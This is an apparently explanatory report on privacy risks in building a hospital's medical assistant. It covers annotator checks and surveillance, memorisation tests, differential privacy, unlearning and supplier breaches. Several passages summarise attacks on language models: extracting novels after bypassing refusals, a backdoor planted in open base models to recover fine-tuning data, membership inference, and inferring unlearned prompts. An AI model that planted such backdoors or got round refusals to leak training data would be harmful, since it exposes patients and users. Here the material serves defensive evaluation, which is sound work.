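A better rule is to investigate after three misses. This would flag about 79% of annotators who mislabel 20% of items, but only about 8% of those who mislabel 5%. The group could distinguish the two kinds of annotator more clearly with 50 or 100 check items spread over several weeks.

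Check items are less effective against deliberate corruption. An annotator who answers honestly except when a message mentions a certain drug will pass every check item that doesn't mention it. Check items also become less effective as annotators recognise them or discuss them with colleagues, so supervisors have to replace them regularly.

When an annotator fails at a task, the group should first consider whether the task was reasonable. In Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive. Big tech should be held accountable*, one researcher describes Brazilian workers who checked facts in posts and advertisements for Meta, on subjects such as politics and floods, without adequate training. Dismissing such workers for mistakes would not improve the labels if their replacements got the same training.

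The draft annotation standard requires the firm to record who made and who changed each corrected label, both versions of the label, and the time of each. If one annotator has been marking bad dosage advice as good, these records make it easier to find all 5,000 of that person's items and have someone else redo them.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Reviewing every safety label protects patients from bad labels, but it increases the burden on annotators because at least two people have to read every disturbing item. The hospital group's 6,000 safety annotations require at least 12,000 readings, which may include messages about suicide, abuse and self-harm.

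*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, says that annotation and content moderation are concentrated in countries with high youth unemployment and weak regulation. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, describes a pattern of low pay, insecure jobs and exposure to harmful content in this work. Down reported that some of Scale AI's workers transcribed the soundtracks of pornographic videos.

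According to Tech Policy Press, the annotation company Appen said it gives contributors access to counselling and wellness programmes and introduced fair pay rates in 2025. Counselling helps people after they have seen distressing material, so a provider also needs to reduce how much they see. The hospital group could let annotators refuse a topic without losing pay, limit the hours they spend on safety work each day and warn them before a distressing message. A classifier can sort messages in advance so that no annotator receives a long run of messages about suicide.

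Insecure employment can also affect the labels. An annotator paid only for finished items has a reason to rush through an upsetting one. Someone who fears dismissal may hide a mistake or fail to report seeing a patient's name on the screen.

### Monitoring annotators

A firm has legitimate reasons to check who its annotators are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training. The advertisements included an image of an account on Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform. A stranger who bought an account from one of the hospital's annotators could read patients' messages without having passed the assessment or signed a confidentiality agreement.

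Monitoring can also go much further than this purpose requires. On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, who write prompts and rank answers.

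The complaints allege that Outlier tracked workers with outside advertising and analytics tools, made them repeat biometric identity checks, and did not answer their requests for their own data. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) names TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook among the companies whose trackers ran on the site. The identity checks used Persona, a verification company.

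The French complaint alleges that an analytics tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). If an annotation firm monitored its annotators with a tool like that while one of them corrected a patient's message for a hospital, the tool could leak parts of the message to another company.

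Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It also said that its tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure correct payment. Some projects use a separate screen-recording tool, which contributors switch on themselves. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when EconoTimes reported them.

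Popular AI (2026) examined Outlier's August 2026 notice about screen monitoring in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. The tool can take a screenshot about once a minute, including other tabs and private notifications. Scale AI normally deletes screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. Automated checks can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

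According to the same notice, Scale AI relies on legitimate interests rather than consent as its legal ground for screen monitoring under the GDPR. This ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Contributors who refuse monitoring can stay on the platform but can't do paid work on projects that require it, so the choice is less free than Scale AI's public reply suggests.

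Taking screenshots of annotators' work would create a large second collection of patient data at the hospital's annotation firm. At one screenshot a minute over an eight-hour day, each annotator would generate 480, and all 40 would generate 19,200. If the firm kept screenshots for seven days, it would hold about 96,000 from five working days, many of them showing a patient's message. Even if the firm strictly limited access to the messages themselves, its fraud team might still be able to view them in the screenshots.

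Lawsuits against Mercor allege that a breach exposed screenshots of contractors' computers, recorded job interviews and facial biometric data, Bindley reported. Mercor disputes the claims. If they are correct, some of the data collected to check on workers ended up harming them.

The hospital group can get most of the security benefit of monitoring from logs on the annotation server. These record which account opened each message, when it did so and whether it tried to export anything, without capturing what else is on an annotator's computer. Screenshots could show that someone pasted a message into another window, but they would miss a photograph taken with a phone. For messages sensitive enough to justify constant observation, a secured site is better than monitoring people's home computers.

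Identity checks can also be less intrusive for a team of 40. A supervisor could compare each annotator's passport with their face on a video call and record the date and result, without saving images of the passport or face. Advertising trackers have no security purpose, so the contract with the annotation firm should ban them from any page where annotators work.

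## Measuring and limiting what a model memorises

The hospital group now trains its model on the web pages, the cleaned patient messages and the annotators' work. Cleaning that catches 99% of identifiers still leaves about 10,000 in the messages, and the model may retain some of them. Nobody can search the model's parameters for a phone number, so the group has to judge what the model retains mainly from its output.

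### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a piece of training text if its parameters retain the text closely enough to reproduce it. Memorisation is verbatim when the model retains the exact wording. Extraction means getting the model to write the text out. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction because a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries only to find out whether the provider trained on it.

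Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from a language model in 2021, and Milad Nasr and colleagues did the same with an early version of ChatGPT in 2023. Since then, researchers have usually tested for memorisation by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it writes the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, so an exact match in ordinary prose is unlikely to be a coincidence.

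The length of a matching passage is a poor guide to whether a model has memorised personal details. A better measure is how improbable the match would be if the model had never seen the record. A clinic's standard 40-word disclaimer could appear in a reply without revealing anything about a patient. A ten-digit phone number is too short to meet the length threshold, but the chance of guessing ten random digits is one in 10 billion.

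### Why some examples stick

Thousands of patients ask whether to take a medicine with food, so their messages shift the model's parameters in similar directions during training and the model learns a general pattern. But when one woman's message includes her phone number, no other message helps the model predict the last six digits, so training can reduce the error on them only by memorising them.

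The small change that one example makes to a model's parameters often fades as later examples change the same parameters. Repetition reinforces it, for instance if the woman signs every message with her number or the clinic's software quotes her first message in each reply. An unusual surname before the number also gives the model a distinctive cue. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that records tended to be easier to recognise as training data if they were longer, contained rarer words or were seen late in training.

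Larger models can store more. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens of clinical guidelines from their training data. The rate was 10.5% for a medical model with 7 billion parameters and 21.8% for its 70-billion-parameter version. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack when the amount of training data stayed the same, but not consistently so when the data increased with model size, as it usually does in practice. The hospital group's data is fixed, because it has 200,000 messages whichever model it chooses.

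### Testing with marker records

To measure memorisation directly, the group can plant records whose content nobody could guess. Staff write 600 messages from invented patients, each ending in a random ten-digit number that belongs to nobody. They pick 300 at random for training and hold back the other 300. They add 100 of the training messages once, 100 five times and 100 twenty times. They have to do this after desensitisation, which would mask the numbers, and after deduplication, which would remove the repeated copies.

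After training, staff give the model the part of each message before the number and count how often it completes the number exactly. They do the same with the markers they held back, where any match would point to a mistake in the test, such as a number leaking into the training set. Comparing the three groups of inserted markers shows how quickly the risk rises with repetition. Staff need to test each message several times, because a model that completes a number 1% of the time will usually not reveal it in a single attempt but has a 63% chance of revealing it at least once in 100.

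If none of the 100 single-copy markers comes back, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 6,000 of the 200,000 messages. With 3,000 single-copy markers and no matches, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, or 200 messages. A more sensitive test compares the probability the model gives to each inserted number with the probabilities it gives to 999 other random numbers. If far more than 1% of the inserted numbers rank in the top ten, the model has retained something, even if it never writes a number out.

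Markers don't show what happens to real messages, which contain ordinary phrases and stray identifiers. To test those, the group holds back 1,000 random messages before training, then runs the same continuation test on them and on 1,000 messages it trained on. It needs the comparison because a model can match text it never saw in this round of training. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an ordinary Llama 3 model scored 5.8% on the clinical guidelines and a version with extra medical training scored 11.3%, so about half of the second score didn't come from the extra training.

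The group should also test the open-weight model before training it further, since it may already have memorised personal data from its original training. The developer's documentation may not be much help in judging this risk. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2026) reviewed 186 release reports from developers and found that coverage of social impacts, a category that includes privacy, was sparse and often superficial.

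### What recovered books show

Books are convenient for studying memorisation because anyone with a copy can check long passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers recovered almost all of it from its first few words.

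Commercial services have refusals and filters that a downloaded model lacks, but these don't always prevent extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They recovered 76.8% of the same novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards. After bypassing refusals, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Newer models may behave differently.

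These results show that a model can refuse to repeat a text and still retain nearly all of it, so the hospital group can't treat a refusal during testing as proof that the data is gone. They don't show that a model would reproduce a patient's message, because that message may appear in the training data only once, whereas a famous novel exists online in many copies and quotations.

A dispute over another book study shows why measurements of memorisation need care. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three commercial-grade models to expand plot summaries and reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of books outside the fine-tuning data. Cooper accepts the longest passages, some hundreds of words long, as real extraction but considers that percentage invalid.

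The study sampled 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book, so a book with 300 excerpts would yield 30,000 outputs, roughly 100 times as much text as the book. The measure counted any run of five matching words. The summaries in the prompts also followed the order of the original and sometimes contained its phrases. Liu and colleagues trimmed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but Cooper argues that this doesn't remove every hint, and that the paper lacks control experiments to show how many matches arise without memorisation. The objection seems right for the percentage. With enough output, a medical model would also match most five-word phrases in a patient's message, such as "twice a day after meals".

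### What comes back from patient records

Studies of medical records are closer to the hospital's case. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for three passes over 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients. They varied how much the person questioning the model knew about a patient, and checked whether the model's output revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

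They reported the results as AUC, which here is the chance that the model's output points more strongly to a diagnosis for a randomly chosen patient who has it than for one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To separate memory from plausible inference, they ran the same test on matched patients whose notes they had never used.

| What the questioner knows | Average AUC for patients in the training data | Difference from patients never used |
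|---|---|---|
| Public facts, such as age and occupation | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Public facts, name and some medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

An appointment reminder contains most of the facts in the last row. With those facts, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, counting only outputs that mentioned the condition. Nearly 96% of outputs contained a run of 30 tokens from the patient's own notes, and these outputs drew on an average of 2.8 notes. A relative who saw one reminder could therefore have obtained text from several visits.

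The same data show that a simple count of copied text exaggerates the harm. Templates, such as lists of symptoms a patient doesn't have, made up 36% of the copied tokens, and 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes.

Ronaghi and colleagues used notes that still contained names, chose patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and tested the model before it was trained as an assistant. The hospital's cleaned messages would give a questioner fewer cues. Ronaghi and colleagues didn't test cleaned notes, so it is unknown how much cleaning reduces the leakage.

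Fine-tuning can cause the same problem with fewer records. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records, and the models regenerated 3,192 identifiers. In a manual review of 200 outputs, 98 contained other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships and treatments. The attacker in this test already had the start of a record, which most strangers would not have.

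Memorisation experiments commonly train a model on the same data several times. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested a model that fills gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Before the model was fine-tuned on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, attempts to recover the emails had almost no success. After five passes over the emails, precision was 18% to 35%, depending on the form of the attack.

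The supplier of the base model can make extraction much easier. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, planted a backdoor in open models, fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples and queried them as an ordinary user would. They recovered up to 76.3% of the users' questions in those examples word for word, or up to 94.9% if they knew the opening words. If the makers of the hospital's base model had planted such a backdoor, they could obtain patients' messages through the public website without breaking into the hospital's computers.

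The attack relies on a default in several training tools, which train the model to predict the user's question as well as the reply. The hospital can change this setting so that the model learns to predict only the annotator's answer, with the patient's message as context. That should weaken the attack considerably, but the answer may still repeat a detail from the message.

### How much membership inference reveals

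To test whether a model was trained on a particular message, a strong attacker trains many comparison models, some with the message and some without it. Models trained on the message should assign it a slightly higher probability. The attacker then checks which group the target model resembles.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters for membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. When a model was trained once on each record, with a typical amount of data for its size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. For a model of 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass over the training data to 0.80 after ten.

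Of the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance. None was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to repeat it.

So a clean extraction test doesn't rule out membership inference against the hospital's model. The attack never reveals the content of a message, but if all the messages come from a clinic for sexually transmitted infections, membership alone reveals something serious about the patient. The AUC figures are averages, so some patients will be easier to identify than others. But an outsider would need the exact message, a lot of computing power and similar data to train the comparison models. The hospital already has the data, so it can run the attack on its own model more easily than most attackers could.

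### Fewer copies and fewer passes

Removing duplicates is the easiest remedy. Software can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies by checking how many short word sequences two messages share. Clinics produce many near-copies because staff paste old notes into new ones. In the study by Ronaghi and colleagues, 37.5% of the revealing, patient-specific passages that the model copied appeared in more than one note by or about the same patient. But they trained only one model, so they couldn't measure how much removing duplicates would have helped.

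Suppose the hospital's software quotes a message in four later replies, so the training data contains five copies. If the group trains for three passes, the model trains on the message 15 times. If the group removes the quotations and trains for one pass, the model trains on it once. The group also has to check its sampling settings, because developers often repeat high-quality sources on purpose, which can undo the reduction.

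With the same computing budget, one pass over more data is safer than several passes over less. Hayes and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.62 after one pass over a full dataset and 0.74 after two passes over half of it. The hospital group should therefore try one pass over all 200,000 messages before considering two over 100,000, and add passes only if the replies improve enough to justify them.

Neither measure helps with a fact that a patient states in fifty different ways, because the messages don't look alike. The group also cannot count on later training to erase what the model has learned. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the content memorised during continued pre-training remained after fine-tuning on new medical tasks.

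### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits memorisation with a mathematical guarantee. It compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one record. Training includes random choices, so each set could produce many different models. The training process M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

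A small epsilon (ε) means that the results are much the same whether or not the data included a given record. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which the epsilon limit fails. *DP-OPD* (2026) uses ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of records, and describes this as a strong privacy setting. But δ = 1/N is about as large as anyone should accept, because a process that published one randomly chosen record in full would also meet it.

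To see what epsilon means, ignore delta and suppose that an attacker starts with a probability p that the hospital used a certain message. After studying the model, the attacker can be justified in raising that probability to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} p}{1 - p + e^{\varepsilon} p}$$

With p = 50% and ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, and the result is 7.39/8.39, or 88%.

| Epsilon | Highest justified belief from a 50% guess | Highest justified belief from a 1% guess |
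|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits for any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and real attacks usually fall well below them. At an epsilon of 8 the formal guarantee is weak, but the training may still prevent a lot of memorisation in practice.

The usual algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training as follows:

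1. Draw a random batch of records, giving each record the same chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate each record's gradient g_i separately. This is a list of numbers that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that record.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is greater than a limit C, shrink it to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the expected batch size B and update the parameters.
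6. Repeat, keeping account of the privacy used so far, and stop before it exceeds the chosen epsilon and delta.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to this update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size and σ for the amount of noise. One woman's phone number can shift the parameters by no more than C in any update, and the noise hides most of that shift. The model still learns the advice to take a medicine with food because thousands of messages shift the parameters in the same direction.

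Large batches help because the noise stays the same size while the useful signal grows. Google's private model VaultGemma used an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences, more than twice the number of messages the hospital owns. With so little data, the group would have to accept more noise in each update, make fewer updates or settle for a weaker privacy guarantee. *DP-SelFT* (2026) also notes that good results from private fine-tuning can require long training schedules, which take a lot of compute for large models.

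### Protecting a patient who wrote fifty messages

The guarantee covers whatever the provider counts as one record. If a record is one message, an epsilon of 2 limits what the model reveals about whether the hospital used that message. For a patient who wrote two messages, epsilon for both together is 4, and an attacker's 50% guess could rise to 98%. For fifty messages, epsilon is 100, and e^100 is so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Delta also grows with the number of messages.

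The mathematics no longer rules out an attacker learning everything about the frequent writer, though that doesn't mean an attacker could. The risk still falls on the wrong people, because patients with long illnesses tend to write the most. By the same simple rule, the group would need an epsilon of 0.04 for each message, and much more noise, to give this patient an overall epsilon of 2.

A better approach is to treat all of a patient's messages as one record. The software combines the messages' gradients before clipping, so a patient who wrote fifty times can change the parameters no more than someone who wrote once. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) recommends this user-level privacy where the provider knows which data belong to whom, as a hospital does. However, the model learns less from patients who write often, and a woman whose three children each write about her dementia would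 still be less protected, because her details belong to three records.

### What VaultGemma gained and lost

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that was at the time the largest open model pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

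The team gave the model the first 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, even when it counted near-matches. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some. But the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and some documents could appear up to seven times. By the simple rule above, the combined epsilon for seven copies would be 14, which formally guarantees almost no protection. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model can generally state a fact that occurs in many sequences.

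The loss of ability was large:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, without differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google estimated the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of it may be due to model design rather than privacy, since Gemma 3 has a newer design than Gemma 2, on which VaultGemma is based.

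For a medical assistant, lost knowledge is also a safety problem. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of longer texts. On science topics, Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%, VaultGemma 39.5% and GPT-2 39.1%. A hospital that chose VaultGemma over Gemma 3 to protect the people in its training data would risk giving patients more false information.

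No larger successor appears among the posts from November 2025 to early October 2026 on Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page. Google has also promoted private fine-tuning with the same software library. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents this fine-tuning as a way for companies to protect their own data. It suits the hospital better than private pre-training because the hospital can start from a capable ordinary model and apply differential privacy only when training on patients' messages. The VaultGemma report warns that private fine-tuning does not protect the original pre-training data.

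One objection to DP-SGD is that it protects against an attacker who has the model's weights, while users of a website see only replies. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) uses this point to argue for adding noise during generation instead of training. The hospital could reasonably want the stronger protection anyway, since someone might steal the weights. It should still try the less demanding measures first, then test whether private fine-tuning makes the replies noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy couldn't effectively stop their backdoor attack without substantially reducing the model's ability, so it doesn't replace checks on the base model.

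### Checking replies for copied text

A provider can also compare each reply with the training data, which requires no change to the model. Software stores a hash of every run of, say, 12 words in the patient messages, then blocks any reply that contains a matching run. It should ignore common templates, or it will block harmless advice. Phone numbers and record numbers are shorter than 12 words, so they need a separate list of hashes. Someone who stole that list could try every possible phone number against it, so the hospital should use a secret key when computing the hashes.

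A check for exact matches misses text that the model has changed slightly. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation when they also counted close matches. A check for close matches would still miss a reply that mentions a patient's HIV infection in different words. The group can compare meanings as well as words, but doing so will flag many ordinary replies, because patients with the same disease write similar things.

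Blocking a reply can itself reveal information. If the assistant answers most questions but stops whenever a reply contains a certain sentence, the user can guess that the sentence was in the training data. A neutral replacement reply is safer than an error message about copied text. Output checks protect only the hospital's own service, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without them.

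### Unlearning and the return of deleted data

A patient may withdraw consent after training, and the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances. Unlearning is further training that tries to make a model behave as though it had never seen chosen data. Ribero (2026) says in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that it is attractive because it avoids the huge cost of retraining from scratch. Some methods increase the model's error on the data it should forget, and others teach it to refuse questions about that data. Both try to preserve the model's other abilities.

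In many tests, the forgotten material came back. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested a Llama 2 model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. After three common methods of unlearning, the model quickly recovered the answers when the researchers fine-tuned it on them. The paper's own method resisted relearning better, but still less than a model retrained without the answers. Any model can learn facts by training on them, but relearning them unusually fast suggests that the unlearning did not fully remove them.

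*BLADE* (2026) found that one training pass over the forgotten data weakened the effect of its new method and a competing one. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge was recoverable. It also notes that harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. The hospital's next routine update to the model could therefore restore a patient's deleted details, even without an attack.

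Unlearning can also draw attention to the people it should protect. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) tested three methods on three families of models and showed that an outsider who saw only a model's written replies could work out which questions it had been made to forget from its unusual pattern of refusals. If an assistant refused to discuss one name but answered questions about others normally, an outsider could infer that this person had probably asked for deletion.

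No test can yet reliably show that a language model has forgotten a record. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) showed that an attacker could distinguish models that had unlearned data from models retrained without it. Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, call reliable evaluation of unlearning an open research question. Google presented a new statistical audit in 2026, but Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, reported that it had not yet been validated on large language models.

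The hospital group can avoid much of this uncertainty by saving a copy of the model just before it trains on any patient messages. When patients ask for deletion, staff remove their messages, along with any example replies and rankings based on them, and repeat the later training from the saved copy. This takes far less computation than pre-training, and a monthly run could cover all the requests received since the last one. The group then has to replace the model in service and delete the old model's weights, including backups.

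## Preventing leaks from the running service

Suppose a patient opens the hospital group's assistant in her browser. She writes that she takes a blood thinner after a clot in her leg, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her back pain, and then asks to move Thursday's appointment. The assistant looks up the medicine's leaflet and her discharge letter, answers, and calls a booking tool that the group has added. The service could leak this conversation even if the model has memorised nothing from its training data, because copies of the conversation pass through several systems, and some systems keep them.

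| Place | Who can read the conversation | What protects it | How a leak would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | The patient, anyone using her unlocked device, browser extensions, outside scripts on the page | Automatic logout, no advertising or analytics scripts | A login from a new device; often nothing |
| Network | Nobody, but the internet provider sees the site's name and the size and timing of encrypted data | Encryption and padding | It wouldn't |
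| Model host | The group's engineers and some of the host's staff | Narrow, short-lived keys and no storage after the reply | Requests from a strange address, or a sudden rise in the bill |
| Retrieved documents | The model, and through it whoever is asking | A permission check before the search | A reply that draws on a document the patient can't open |
| Tools | The booking system and its operators | Permission for one task, with fixed destinations | Actions that nobody requested |
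| Logs | Engineers, analysts and their suppliers | Private storage and early deletion | Large downloads, or a warning from an outside researcher |
| Human support | Support staff and the company that runs their ticket system | Access to one open case at a time | Staff opening conversations without a matching request |

The group has the least control over the browser. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users, had been copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the extension reads the page after the browser has decrypted it. A hospital phone app would at least keep browser extensions out.

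### Keys held by a supplier

The hospital group rents the computers that run its model, so the hosting company may hold copies of the group's data and keys to its systems. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the attackers took billing information and customers' secrets (keys and tokens that let programs into other systems). On 24 October the attackers got in again through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and reached more customer data. According to David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*, Fireworks has not explained how the attackers obtained the first credentials.

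Uber had built a cloud environment for its supplier Fireworks. On 7 October, attackers entered it using Fireworks' valid credentials and took images of driving licences, along with names, addresses and birth dates. The theft affected 149,346 people, according to state filings cited by Lilly (2026) in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*. Uber's alerts never fired, David reports, perhaps because the activity looked like Fireworks' usual work. Encrypting the files would not have helped, since storage systems normally decrypt files for anyone with a valid key. Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October and Uber cut the connection, but Uber's notice is dated 10 November, 34 days after the theft, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). Uber had seen no misuse of the data by then.

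The attackers used one key to get many others at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had given Fireworks access to read-only storage that held records of its coding agents' sessions, and a few of those records contained credentials. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attackers used those credentials to enter the company's business software, where they found source code, support emails and more credentials. On 29 October they planted a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store that Cursor's users download from. Up to 5,000 people may have received it in the 11 hours before Cursor took it down.

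Notion, a maker of workplace software, used Fireworks to classify AI chat transcripts for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that on 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a small stolen dataset, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected the next morning and deleted everything it held at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks said that attackers might also have had real customer data. The chats came from fewer than 1% of workspaces. Most had no label showing who wrote them, but the text could still contain names or passwords that the writer had typed.

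No public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses. But in two of them, the supplier had access to stored copies made for a secondary purpose, which was training at Cursor and usage statistics at Notion. Fireworks said that its live service keeps no data by default and that it had found no evidence of leaked prompts or replies (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). A hospital would put nine million conversations at risk if it negotiated zero retention for the assistant's replies but then sent the host 90 days of transcripts to count popular topics. It could instead label each conversation by topic when the conversation ends and keep only the label.

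The group can also restrict each key to one folder, make it expire within hours, and accept it only from the supplier's network addresses. Cursor expanded its network restrictions after the breach. Such restrictions stop a thief who tries the key from elsewhere, but not one working inside the supplier's machines, as the October attackers were at one point. The group therefore needs a rehearsed way to disconnect a supplier within minutes, and staff should know beforehand what the assistant will tell patients while its model is unavailable.

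The attackers apparently aimed to resell access to models, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Greig cites investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. A spending alarm may therefore reveal a stolen key before any data alarm does.

### Keeping training away from the live service

GB/T 45654-2025, from the Standardization Administration of China, requires providers to separate the training environment, physically or logically, from the one that runs the finished model, to prevent leaks and improper access. The hospital group's training environment holds the 200,000 patient messages and the annotators' work, and engineers there try new software and need broad permissions. The live environment has to accept requests from the internet. If the two share accounts or storage, someone who breaks into the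 website can copy the training data, and a compromised library in a training job, as LiteLLM was, can read current conversations.

In the second Fireworks intrusion, the attackers moved from research machines to customer data, which separating the two should prevent. According to 杨, Fireworks later moved some training jobs into an environment with extra network and storage protection. Cursor ships its product from a separate code system, and the attackers who copied some of its archived code never reached that system.

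Physical separation puts training and the live service on different machines, while logical separation gives them different accounts, keys and network rules on shared machines. Logical separation is cheaper, but one mistaken rule can break it. Either way, the hospital needs only two routes between training and the live service. One carries tested model weights to the live service, and the other carries back conversations that patients have agreed to share, after desensitisation. Staff can test whether other routes are blocked by trying to open training files from a live server with that server's own key. The attempt should fail and raise an alarm, and the test is worth repeating after every change to the network.

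### Open databases and public links

A database left open to the internet can leak data without anyone stealing a key. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined the public internet addresses of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and within minutes found a database with no password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text, and an outsider could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz contacted the company.

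A year later, 404 Media reported a much bigger case. A wrongly configured database behind Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions to other companies' models, let an outside researcher reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Neither discovery needed sophisticated techniques, so the hospital group could find the same mistake before an outsider does by scanning all its addresses from outside every day. Cloud companies also offer a setting that blocks public access to all of an account's storage, even if an engineer makes a single folder public.

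Shared links can leak conversations even when the sharing feature works as designed. ChatGPT users could share a chat as a web page, and for a while in 2025 they could tick a box that let search engines list it. In July, Fast Company found about 4,500 of these chats through Google, including some about users' mental health. OpenAI removed the option, acknowledging that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. Removing the search listings didn't delete existing copies, and 404 Media reported that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared chats.

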